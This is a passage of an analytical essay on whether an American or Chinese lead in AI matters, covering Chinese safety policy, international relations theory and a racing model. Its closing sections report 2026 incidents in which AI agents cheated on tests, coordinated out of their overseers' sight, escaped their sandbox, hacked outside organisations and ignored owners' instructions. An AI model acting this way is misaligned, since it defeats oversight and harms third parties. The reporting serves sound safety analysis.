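A sceptic in the same discussion asked where China's counterparts to the British and American AI safety institutes were, which of its leading scientists had warned about extinction, whether any of its laboratories had published a detailed plan for handling dangerous capabilities, and whether any employee had resigned in protest. Another reader replied by citing *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) by Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore. It counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of frontier AI and 11 main research groups, so China did have a small AI safety field.

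China's AI safety effort has since grown. In February 2025 China set up the China AI Safety and Development Association as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues found that its main job was to represent China in international discussions, and that it did not seem to be set up to test models itself. In autumn 2026 ByteDance's AI laboratory announced an alignment and preparedness team and began hiring ten researchers. The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* cites a state-backed newspaper's claim that this was the first such division at a frontier laboratory in China.

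Companies and state bodies also test models. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* describes an independent assessment that found DeepSeek's version 4.1 much safer than earlier versions, although in some cases the model prioritized finishing a task over following restrictions. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body, invites companies to register for its safety assessments.

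The government's main statement on these risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that it isn't binding but may show which standards and regulations will come next. The third version, published in September 2026, warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI that might exceed human control. A May 2026 policy goes further by listing "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) and telling developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from bad behaviour. Officials are also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, says would be the first in the world.

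Loss of control is still not a top priority in China. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI might escape control but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes an official report on agents that deals mainly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems, although it includes some ways for people to intervene. Concordia also monitors frontier models itself. Its main finding for the first quarter of 2026, reported in *AI Safety in China*, was that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, Concordia's measures of risk had risen severalfold.

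As of late 2026, then, the Chinese government does not ignore loss of control, though the claim that China does less work on it is better supported. It is less clear whether this has made Chinese models more dangerous. One theory is that training models to censor themselves also teaches them to deceive. The June essay found no evidence of this. In the most recent comparison it cites, the Chinese model GLM-5 deceived in 14.5 per cent of cases, against about 47 and 59 per cent for two OpenAI models. But those were the only American models in the test, and both were open models rather than OpenAI's best. In the American test of DeepSeek that Anthropic cites, the Chinese model complied with far more malicious requests, which gave the opposite impression. The two tests measured different faults, and neither is much of a guide to how a far more capable model would behave.

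### What the Chinese government says it wants

Xi's public position is that humans must stay in control of AI. When he met President Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he said the two countries should work together on the risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency's account in Global Times (2026).

The Chinese government also says that AI should benefit every country and that no bloc should control it. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, China proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI, and the conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* found detailed safety proposals in the plan but no clear way to carry them out, and few details about the organisation. In September 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman asked all parties to promote the "open and inclusive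 development of AI for good and for all". *China Daily* added that a safety framework that excluded China would not be "quite global".

Many poorer countries would prefer this to joining a coalition on American terms. But a country in second place has obvious reasons to favour sharing and oppose blocs, just as American companies have reasons to favour restrictions on Chinese ones. China might change its position once it was ahead.

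Beijing also uses "safety" in a broader sense. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the party's political goals remain central to the concept, and that parts of what the state calls safety would be unsafe by the standards of freer societies. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) reports that China has built political requirements into its technical standards for generative AI. So a Chinese regulator may treat a model that criticises the party and a model that escapes its operators as the same kind of failure. Officials trying to prevent the first may build tools that also help prevent the second, roughly as Shih predicts. But the "human control" those tools provide could be the party's control over everyone else.

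### Who would share the wealth

The June essay concludes that China probably won't win the race, but that a Chinese win wouldn't be much worse. Its case for China rests mostly on the chance of stopping a rogue AI. If AI turned out to be easy to control, the writer, a citizen of an American ally, would still slightly prefer the United States, though as the better of two bad options.

One reader said he would rather trust the heads of American AI companies than the Communist Party. The writer doubted that anyone would get that choice, because the US government would probably take over a project that came close to superintelligence, just as it would have taken over private companies about to build the first atomic bomb. The relevant comparison would then be between the Communist Party and whoever was president.

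One argument is that the United States would probably share the wealth from AI unequally, since it has been the world's largest economy for decades and still shares its wealth very unequally. Someone in the 2025 discussion spoke more favorably of China, arguing that it keeps its capitalists under control and would be more likely to spread the gains. In a separate discussion, a defender of China imagined a software engineer whose childhood village had no electricity.

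The engineer's story is believable, since China's growth after Mao was extraordinary. But Taiwan and South Korea also grew very fast, first as dictatorships and then, at least in South Korea's case, as a democracy, so rapid growth doesn't require one-party rule. Xi has also spoken against "welfarism". In the 2025 discussion, a critic noted that Xi tends to respond to economic trouble by investing in strategic industries instead of giving households more to spend. The same critic thought American policy could change quickly if AI took away many people's incomes, since voters can replace the government every few years.

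America's current inequality is well documented, but people can only guess how either government would divide wealth that does not exist yet, and the guess is harder for those who live in neither country. China's repression of the Uyghurs is a reason to fear how it would treat people who resisted its rule, but foreigners have also suffered from American wars and coups.

### What people in other countries think

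*China Edges Past U.S. in Global Approval Ratings* (Ray, Vigers and Ritter) reports how people in more than 130 countries rated the leadership of the major powers in Gallup's 2025 polls. The first three rows below give the median country's figure. The last row gives the share of countries where one power's net approval was at least ten points higher than the other's.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
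| Approve | 36% | 31% |
| Disapprove | 37% | 48% |
| Net approval | −1 | −15 |
| Countries leaning towards it | 54% | 16% |

China's five-point lead in approval is its largest in nearly 20 years of polling. But in 45 per cent of countries, more people disapproved than approved of each power, and most of the countries that leaned towards China did so only weakly. The June essay concludes from the poll that most people would not be comfortable with either country winning the AI race. That may be true, but Gallup asked about national leadership and didn't mention AI.

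The poll is also poor evidence about political systems, because approval of the United States has changed a lot under the same constitution. It was 49 per cent in 2009, fell to 30 per cent in the first year of Trump's first term, and dropped from 39 to 31 per cent between 2024 and 2025. Of the four powers in the survey, Germany, a democracy, had the highest approval, at 48 per cent, and Russia, an autocracy, had the lowest, at 26 per cent.

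## The case that rivalry makes great powers behave alike

People who argue over an American or a Chinese lead in AI usually compare the two governments. Structural realists, who belong to a school of international relations theory, think we can learn little from this comparison about how either country would treat other states. They think a great power's conduct abroad depends mainly on how strong it is compared with other states, and much less on how it chooses its rulers. If they are right, a democracy that led in AI would treat its rivals much as an autocracy would.

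### Why position might matter more than political system

In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz defended the theory he had founded. He starts from the anarchy between states. A shopkeeper who is robbed can call the police, but an invaded country can only fight or hope that somebody helps. Each state therefore has to provide for its own security, and it can never be sure that a friend won't become an enemy. These pressures push states with very different governments into similar habits, which realists call balancing. They arm themselves and join together against whichever state is becoming too strong, as the coalitions against Napoleon and Hitler did.

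John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago gives a harsher version in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). Besides anarchy, he assumes that great powers can always hurt each other, can't know each other's intentions, want above all to survive, and act rationally to survive. Since no state can know how much power will be enough in twenty years, he concludes that each should get as much as it can. Waltz disagreed, arguing that a state that grabs too much frightens others into uniting against it.

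Mearsheimer thinks no state can rule the whole world, mainly because it is hard to send armies across oceans. He allows one exception, a state with such nuclear superiority that its rivals could not hit back. A lead in AI that let a state disarm all others would be the same kind of exception.

### What a realist expects from a leading AI power

Suppose AI can be turned into military strength and a rival is a few months behind. The leader doesn't know what the rival will do once it catches up, and nobody can enforce the rival's promises, so the rival's progress makes the leader less safe even if the rival means no harm. The leader therefore has reason to slow it down by withholding chips, guarding secrets, hiring away scientists and perhaps sabotaging laboratories. The rival has equally good reasons to steal what it can, make its own chips and look for allies among countries that fear the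 leader. This reasoning doesn't depend on either country's political system, so a realist would expect the same moves if the United States were an autocracy and China a democracy.

American policy fits this theory fairly well. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer traces this partly to a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by describing a race for "global dominance". But several of Trump's advisers thought the US would win by getting the world to use American technology, and they preferred Chinese AI to run on American chips rather than Chinese ones. So two administrations in the same position, facing the same rival, reached nearly opposite conclusions about selling chips. Both wanted to stay ahead, as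 a realist can reply, but if the theory explains only that shared goal, it is much less useful for predicting what a leader will do.

China fits this argument less well. Transformer reports that the government's main plan for AI never mentions AGI, and that the government has made no concerted effort to bring the country's computing power under central control, which a state-led AGI project would require. Chinese officials may not believe that AGI is close, and rivalry can only push a government to act on dangers that its leaders see.

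### When there is no rival left

Realists argue that pressure from rivals makes great powers behave alike. That pressure should ease when one state no longer has a serious rival, which matters a great deal for the long run. Waltz accepts this limit, writing that without counterweights "a country's internal impulses prevail".

His own example is NATO, the American-led military alliance. He had expected it to wither once the Soviet Union was gone, but it took in new members instead. Although he founded structural realism, he explains this expansion, the main policy of the world's strongest state, by American domestic politics. President Clinton wanted the votes of Americans with roots in Eastern Europe, and arms manufacturers wanted customers.

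Realism therefore predicts that rivals will behave alike during a race, but it allows for very different conduct after one of them wins. It gives no reason to think that a lasting democratic order and a lasting autocratic one would be equally good (g in the formula), because that comparison concerns the period after the rivalry ends. Waltz does warn about dominant powers of both kinds, arguing that even a restrained one frightens weaker states and that dominant powers tend to take on too many tasks abroad and exhaust themselves. He therefore expected a world with a single great power to be the least durable arrangement. But that forecast depends on other states being able to catch up, and a decisive strategic advantage might prevent that.

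### The democratic peace

Liberal critics of realism think that political systems affect how states behave even during rivalry. Their best evidence is the democratic peace, the finding that established democracies have almost never fought wars against each other. The political scientist Jack Levy described it as the closest thing to an empirical law in international relations.

The democratic peace finding depends on how researchers define war and democracy. For war, they usually follow the Correlates of War project, which requires at least 1,000 battle deaths in fighting between states. That excludes cases such as Chile in the early 1970s, where the United States undermined the elected president, Salvador Allende, without open force. Judgments about which countries are democracies can also change. Some American scholars admired imperial Germany as a model of modern democratic government,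 but in 1914 the countries fighting it decided it was not a democracy.

The main dispute is over why democracies rarely fight each other. Those who credit democracy say that democracies carry their habits of compromise into foreign policy, or that leaders who need the consent of voters and legislatures can't easily rush into war. Christopher Layne, a realist, thinks that fear of third parties often kept the peace. In 1898 Britain and France nearly fought over Fashoda, an outpost on the Nile, and on this view they drew back because neither could risk a war while Germany was watching. John Mueller suggests that other conditions produce both democracy and peace. The Cold War makes the cause harder to identify, because most democracies were then on the same side against the Soviet Union. The pattern is real, but nobody has shown that it would survive without common enemies.

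Even if democracy is the cause, the finding covers only pairs of democracies. Waltz cites Michael Doyle, who revived the idea in the 1980s, as observing that democracies fight at least their share of wars against non-democracies. If the United States led in AI, the democratic peace could give some comfort to Japan and France but none to China. China might even have more to fear from a democracy, since Waltz argues that democracies sometimes fight autocracies to make them democratic. Amodei's 2024 plan, which aimed at an "eternal 1991", would not reassure Chinese officials about this.

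### Can a dominant democracy tie its own hands?

In *After Victory* (2001), the Princeton political scientist G. John Ikenberry argues that a dominant state can ease the fear it creates by agreeing to limits on its power. He compares the settlements that followed the great wars ending in 1815, 1918 and 1945. The winner of such a war has more power than it can expect to keep. It can dominate other states, withdraw, or accept rules that limit what it may do in return for weaker states accepting its leadership. With this bargain, the winner doesn't have to force everyone to obey, and the rules may go on serving its interests after its advantage has shrunk.

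Ikenberry thinks democracies can make this bargain more convincingly. Foreign governments can follow an open debate in Washington, lobby Congress and see a change of policy coming. A treaty the Senate has ratified is also harder to abandon quietly than a ruler's private promise. His best case is the order the United States built after 1945, with NATO and new institutions for money and trade. Western Europe asked American troops to stay instead of uniting against the strongest country in the world.

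Waltz replies that strong states keep such rules only while the rules suit them. In 1971 President Nixon abandoned the post-war monetary system when it no longer served American interests. The United States later mined Nicaraguan waters and denied the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, which it had previously accepted. In 1991 it warned its European allies against taking independent positions on defence.

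Both can be partly right, since a rule that a state sometimes breaks may still restrain it the rest of the time. But Ikenberry's bargain worked when each side had something the other needed. In 1949 the United States wanted bases in Europe and European help against the Soviet Union. A state with a decisive strategic advantage in AI, and with automated factories and armed forces, might need very little from anyone. Keeping order by force might also take so little effort that restraint would no longer be worthwhile. The state's own courts, legislature and voters would then be the only remaining limits on it, and the entente strategy's promise to share the benefits of AI would depend on them too.

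### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Between those dates, a democracy was the only country with the most powerful weapon yet made. A realist would expect it to try to keep its monopoly, and to some extent it did. In 1946 Congress cut off the sharing of atomic secrets even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. The United States offered international control in the Baruch Plan of June 1946 (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*), but the plan came to nothing. Still, the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had the bomb.

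Some American officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union first, or at least wanted the option. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, traces the idea through the war plans of the time. Planners expected any war with the Soviet Union to be total and meant to win it by bombing Soviet industry. Since no defence could stop every bomber, it seemed best to hit Soviet bombers before they took off. In December 1947 a board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended redefining aggression so that American forces could strike first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider this. Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who sat on the board, argued for a largely nuclear preventive war in a classified memo. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College from 1947, taught his students that destroying an enemy's air power in advance was defence.

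Civilians also raised the idea of preventive war, including Winston Churchill while he was out of office. Scholars still disagree about the philosopher Bertrand Russell's position. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, concludes that Russell publicly supported a form of preventive war, while *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* defends him, arguing that he proposed only a conditional threat meant to prevent war. Such a threat works only if the other side believes it, so his policy could still have ended in war.

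President Truman rejected all of this. "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace", he wrote in his memoirs. In August 1950, after the monopoly had ended, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". The government disowned the speech. Soon afterwards Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview and lost his post.

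The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report for the Pentagon, reviews the possible explanations. One is that the United States had too few bombs. Counts declassified later show about 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. An official 1949 study, described by Gentile, estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry and might make the population more determined to fight. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. Another explanation is that Washington thought it had more time, because most American experts expected the Soviet test to come years later than it did.

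The Office of Net Assessment report treats these explanations as partial at best. If the government had badly wanted to preserve its monopoly, it could have built more bombs and kept a larger army. The report gives most weight to Americans' conviction that they were not the kind of people who start wars.

That is a good objection to the small-stockpile explanation, but it doesn't prove that democracy made the difference. Americans had just fought a world war and wanted their soldiers home. An exhausted autocracy might have disarmed as well, and the Soviet Union did cut its forces, though by less. Democracy added a way for tired voters to punish a president who ignored them.

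By 1954 the United States was less weary and had more than a thousand bombs, yet President Eisenhower's National Security Council formally rejected preventive war. Americans' reluctance to start wars evidently had some effect, although by then the Soviet Union could have retaliated, at least against Europe. Autocracies have also held back. Soviet officials hinted in 1969 at attacking China's nuclear facilities, as American officials had discussed doing in 1963 and 1964, but neither country attacked. The small American stockpile probably best explains why a preventive war looked unattractive before 1949, and the dislike of starting wars helps explain why the government did so little to change that.

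None of this is very reassuring about a state with a much larger lead. Truman could have disarmed the Soviet Union only by killing enormous numbers of people and perhaps losing Western Europe. A state far ahead in AI might be able to disable a rival's laboratories or weapons quickly, secretly and with few deaths. Democracies have been much less reluctant to carry out attacks of that kind. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have used a computer worm, Stuxnet, to wreck Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, with no public debate beforehand. The leader would also have a better idea than Truman did of when its advantage was about to end, since anyone can test a rival's public models.

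### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Restraint was arguably also in America's interest during its nuclear monopoly, so we can't tell from that case whether domestic politics ever overrides interest. Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is a better test.

Between 1791 and 1805 British ships carried 52 per cent of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic, and in 1805–06 British colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar. Parliament nonetheless banned the slave trade in 1807, and Britain spent the next sixty years pressing other countries to end it. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), call this the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the effort, mostly from disease, and that it cost 1.78 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. By comparison,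 rich countries gave an average of 0.23 per cent of their income in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996.

Patrols, courts and diplomacy account for only 0.05 points of the 1.78 per cent. The two largest items, worth about 0.55 points each, are the profits Britain gave up by leaving the slave trade and the exports it lost as its West Indian colonies declined. These are estimates of what Britain would have earned had it gone on trading in slaves. The items in the table also add up to 1.95 per cent, so "nearly 2 per cent" is a better description of the total. Even so, Britons knew they were paying. In 1833 Parliament voted £20 million to compensate slave owners, and expected this to require a 4 per cent tax rise for ten years. Keeping out cheaper slave-grown sugar cost consumers at least £5 million a year from 1835 to 1846.

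The campaign also harmed Britain's security. It caused a war scare with the United States in 1841 and soured relations with France, forcing Britain in 1845 to suspend an agreement that let each navy search the other's merchant ships. Kaufmann and Pape find little support for the hidden motives a realist might suspect, such as control of the seas or damage to competitors. The West African naval bases were far from the valuable trade routes, and making slaves scarcer raised the price of tropical goods for British buyers.

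Britain's naval campaign against the slave trade had poor results for decades. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that the campaign occupied more than 14 per cent of the Royal Navy at its height, and that its patrols freed about 150,000 people in total. Slavers were shipping about 525,000 people across the Atlantic every decade. The turning point came in 1850, when Brazil, the largest remaining market, enforced a ban after the Royal Navy had begun seizing slave ships in Brazilian waters.

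Britain did all this because of an unusual minority, the Protestants outside the Church of England known as Dissenters, who supplied most of the abolitionist movement's energy and money. Many believed that God would punish the whole nation for slavery, and they saw the planters as allies of the aristocracy and the established church that oppressed them at home. The three largest Dissenting denominations made up only about 6 per cent of adults in the mid-1830s, but after the electoral reform of 1832 Dissenters were about 21 per cent of voters and often held the balance between the two main parties. Conservatives had accepted abolition in 1807 partly because it was popular and threatened their power less than other proposed reforms. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that the abolitionists needed both conviction and luck in forming coalitions.

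This is strong evidence against the view that position alone decides what a great power does. It also supports the moral-progress argument for a democratic lead, since a small group with demanding moral views changed a superpower's policy by arguing, petitioning and voting. But Britain was hardly a full democracy, since even after 1832 only one man in seven could vote. Competition between parties and freedom to organise seem to have mattered more than the number of voters.

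Waltz could reply that domestic impulses could prevail in Britain because no other navy came close to the Royal Navy after 1815. That is a fair reading, and it suggests that a state with a much larger lead in AI would have even more freedom to follow its conscience. A cost of 2 per cent of income would hardly trouble a country whose economy AI had made many times larger, and no equivalent of France could make it back down. But a state can also use this freedom for worse purposes. In 1839, in the middle of the campaign against slavery, Britain went to war with China after Chinese officials destroyed opium belonging to British merchants.

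The abolitionists' methods may carry over less well than Britain's freedom of action. British politicians gave way because they needed Dissenters' votes and feared unrest if they refused every reform. Politicians with automated police and soldiers would no longer fear unrest, so reformers could put pressure on them only through votes.

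## The case that control of AI matters more than who builds it

Realists and their liberal critics both assume that a state with a large lead in AI can control its own systems. If it can't, its interests and values will have little influence on what happens next. Some researchers think a race will most likely end in this loss of control, and that debating whether the United States or China should lead is therefore a distraction.

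### A race with no human winner

The best-known version of the argument is Max Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024), an essay against the entente strategy. Tegmark thinks the race to AGI is a "suicide race", in which both sides lose enormously as soon as either one crosses the finish line, because people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He contrasts this with an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser.

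The predicted time until AGI kept getting shorter in the years before he wrote, while research on controlling AI progressed more slowly than many people in the field had expected. Most alignment work, which is meant to give AI systems goals that match ours, only trained language models not to say bad things. He compared this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expected the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, databases and other tools, and thought research on controlling such hybrids had hardly begun.

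Tegmark thinks racing makes this worse. If a coalition of democracies scales up quickly, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will cut corners on safety. The government that finishes first will then have a system it can't control. Tegmark thinks an "eternal 1984" with a non-human Big Brother is more likely than the "eternal 1991" Amodei hoped for.

Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree with Tegmark that AI smarter than people could take over. They disagree with him about whether its builders would let that happen, so he challenges anyone who has a plan for controlling AGI to publish it. He rejects commercial secrecy as an excuse because a company that lost the race would be much better off if the winner's AGI were under control, so it should want its rivals to have the plan. His argument is a good one for general methods, but a detailed plan might also reveal how to build the system.

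The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), also calls AI itself the race's "inevitable winner" and says it could win without a revolt. Companies and governments might hand over one decision after another because AI was faster and cheaper than people, until people had little left to decide. An elected government under pressure from competitors could give up control this way as easily as a one-party state.

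Both men want countries to build "tool AI" instead. Tegmark defines it as controllable AI that helps us achieve particular goals, such as designing drugs or driving cars. Each country would set safety standards out of self-interest, as it already does for aircraft, and would forbid AGI until its developers could quantify the risk and show that it was very low. Critics replied that the definition assumes we know which systems we can control, which is the hard part. A capable and obedient assistant could also help someone build a system that wasn't obedient.

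### Why the builder could still matter

Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that humans lose control of AI, there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will command the most powerful technology ever made, and it may matter a great deal who that is. With k at 0.1 and the opening section's other numbers unchanged, the direct effect of having a democracy lead is 0.009g, a seventh of the original 0.063g. The leader's political system would be irrelevant only if humans were certain to lose control.

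Some supporters of a race argue that if China will build superintelligence whatever the United States does, American restraint won't save anyone, and it leaves China in charge in the 10 per cent of futures where humans keep control of the AI. On those assumptions, racing is the better choice for the United States even if disaster is very likely.

The argument is valid, but it treats the 90 per cent chance of losing control as fixed. If racing makes control harder, the United States has to weigh a better chance of leading against a lower chance that anyone keeps control of AI. Small gains in control are also valuable. If keeping control is worth g, the whole difference between a democratic and an autocratic leader, 0.009g, is worth the same as raising the chance of control from 10 to 10.9 per cent. Control can therefore matter more than who builds AI, even though who builds it still matters.

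The argument also assumes that China's choice doesn't depend on America's. Tegmark, by contrast, assumes that a Western race virtually guarantees a Chinese one, but he offers little evidence. Neither side knows how the Chinese government would respond to American restraint.

### How fear of the other side raises the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to show how a race to build the first powerful AI can make control less likely. Chance sets each team's capability, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

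The teams also differ from gamblers in an ordinary contest because they care who else might win. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams, and nobody yet knows how capable any team is, including their own. Capability can be anything from 0 to a maximum µ. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount x, two things happen:

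- Its chance of winning rises by x/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so it gains x × se/µ.
- It already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by x. This costs it x/n.

Teams keep cutting safety until the gain from a further cut equals the loss, which happens at a safety level of s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

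With two teams, a µ of 0.5 and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. If enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 50 per cent. With five teams and an enmity of 1, it is 90 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know more, and their formulas give these risks for two teams with µ at 0.5:

| What the teams know about capability | Risk at enmity 1 | Risk at enmity 0.5 |
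|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 50% |
| Each knows only its own | 83% | 78% |
| Each knows both | 83% | 67% |

In all these cases, the race is safest when the teams know nothing. At the lower level of enmity, the race is less dangerous when each team knows both teams' capabilities than when it knows only its own. The last row is probably closest to the contest between American and Chinese companies, since anyone can look up how their public models score on tests.

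Enmity is directly related to g. Suppose a lasting democratic order is worth 100 points, a lasting autocratic one 40 and loss of control nothing. A democracy's enmity is then 0.6, because it would lose 60 points if the autocracy won and 100 in a disaster. If the leaders on each side came to believe that life under the other's system would be worthless, enmity would rise to 1. In the case where nobody knows anyone's capability, this would raise the chance of disaster from 58 to 75 per cent.

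So the belief that the rival's political system is terrible increases the danger, whether or not it is true. This is awkward for people who favour a democratic lead because they think g is very large, since the more people they persuade, the more risk their own side will accept to avoid losing. They may still be right about g. But even two teams with an enmity of 1 have a reason to hold back together. In the first case in the table, each can expect a value of only 0.125 from racing, and would get 0.5 if both took full precautions.

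When both teams know each other's capability, the follower's fear matters most. The follower can still win by taking fewer precautions than the leader, so the leader must take enough risk to make that not worth trying. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.2, its safety level is 0.2 if enmity is 1, and 0.4 if enmity is 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues give both teams the same enmity, but here the follower's enmity limits the leader. If the United States leads, how cautious it can be depends partly on how much Chinese leaders dread an American victory. Amodei's offer to share the benefits of AI could lower that dread, and talk of an eternal 1991 could raise it. The same result supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a longer lead leaves more room for caution.

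### Does safety really cost that much speed?

In the model, with µ at 0.5, a team that drops all its precautions gains twice as much as the largest possible difference in skill could give it. Scott Alexander, in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), argues that real precautions hold developers back far less. Under the main American safety bills of the time, large developers would have to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He estimated that this would add about 1 per cent to the cost of training a model, and that the next round of demands might add another 1 per cent. The United States then had about ten times as much computing power as China, so with both sets of rules American companies could train models about 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of 10 times.

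If Alexander is right, chips and skill decide the race and skimping on safety hardly helps, so µ is high. At a high enough µ, the model predicts that every team will take full precautions, however much they hate each other. But Alexander was estimating the cost of tests and paperwork. Stopping a training run because the system is behaving badly costs much more, and that precaution may matter most if control is in doubt.

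### How much control is a lead worth?

Under the opening section's illustrative numbers, replacing an autocratic leader with a democratic one has a direct effect of 0.063g. Racing can't guarantee that change. If it raises a democracy's chance of leading from 50 to 80 per cent, the expected gain is 0.3 × 0.063g, or about 0.019g.

The loss is the fall in k, the chance of keeping control, multiplied by C, the value of keeping it. If C equals g, a fall of 1.9 percentage points cancels the gain, so a race that lowered k from 70 to 68 per cent would leave supporters of democracy slightly worse off by their own standards.

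The answer depends heavily on how likely a lead is to become dominance. If d is 0.9 instead of 0.3, the gain triples to 0.057g, and racing is worthwhile unless it reduces the chance of keeping control by more than 5.7 percentage points. Someone who put d, s and l all at 0.9 could accept a reduction of 15 points. That would be reasonable for a person who expected the winner to rule the world permanently and was confident that American democracy would survive this. But if C is three times g, even that person should accept a reduction of only 5 points. People who think a lasting autocracy would be worse than extinction could accept more risk, since for them g could be larger than C.

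Thirty points is also a generous estimate of what skipping safety precautions could achieve, because "racing" covers several policies and some of them barely affect safety. A government could restrict chip exports, for example, and still require every precaution. Alexander cites an estimate that selling advanced chips to China could shrink the American advantage in new computing power to about twofold, from between tenfold and thirtyfold. A 2 per cent saving on training costs is tiny by comparison. If export controls account for most of the 30 points and skipping precautions for only one, skipping them gains 0.0006g, and a loss of less than a tenth of a point of control would outweigh that.

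Nobody can measure the chance of keeping control of AI to within two percentage points, or even fifteen. But events in 2026 give some idea of how careful companies in the leading democracy were about keeping it.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company lost control of some of its agents during tests of their hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. In May, during training, some of them began leaving notes for each other on an internal software service, and others found a way online. An OpenAI team noticed both problems in late May, but the people who dealt with a security incident on 5 July didn't understand the significance of these problems. The repairs they made happened to wipe the agents' message board. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had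 built a new one.

Between 11 and 13 July, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's servers, looking for answers to a test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI's own monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July, and OpenAI connected its model to the breach on 20 July.

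The agents weren't trying to take over anything. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who worked on the investigation as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 in the test, OpenAI's models had never solved 198, and those made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents had already got an answer by cheating, but kept attacking because they wrongly believed the scoring system would require more. Some refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

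OpenAI could stop the agents once it knew what they were doing, so this was not loss of control in the full sense. The failure is still worrying, partly because it was avoidable. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It later found that the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when run with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get.

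This is mixed evidence about k. Existing safeguards would have helped a great deal, which makes control look more achievable than Tegmark suggests, at least for present systems. But OpenAI, one of the world's leading AI companies, had those safeguards and didn't use them, so control could easily vary by a few points depending on how much care a company takes. OpenAI doesn't blame competition for the lapse, and nobody has shown that fear of China caused it.

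### Other companies and the pauses

Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three organisations (Mousicos, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*, 2026). A week later, Meta said that one of its models had exploited another company's security flaw during a test (Maundrill, *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*, 2026). The three companies reportedly shared a testing contractor, which Ofonagoro treats as a risk in its own right (*OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, 2026). If they did share one, the incidents are weaker evidence of a problem common to all AI models than three independent failures would be.

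More cases emerged in the autumn, including some that happened outside of tests. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* lists an unsanctioned attempt, involving Google's Gemini agents, to hack a nonprofit. It also describes a Meta agent that read an employee's private messages, and two xAI agents that tried 31 times in five days to get into a security company's apps. One owner had told an agent four times not to act on its own.

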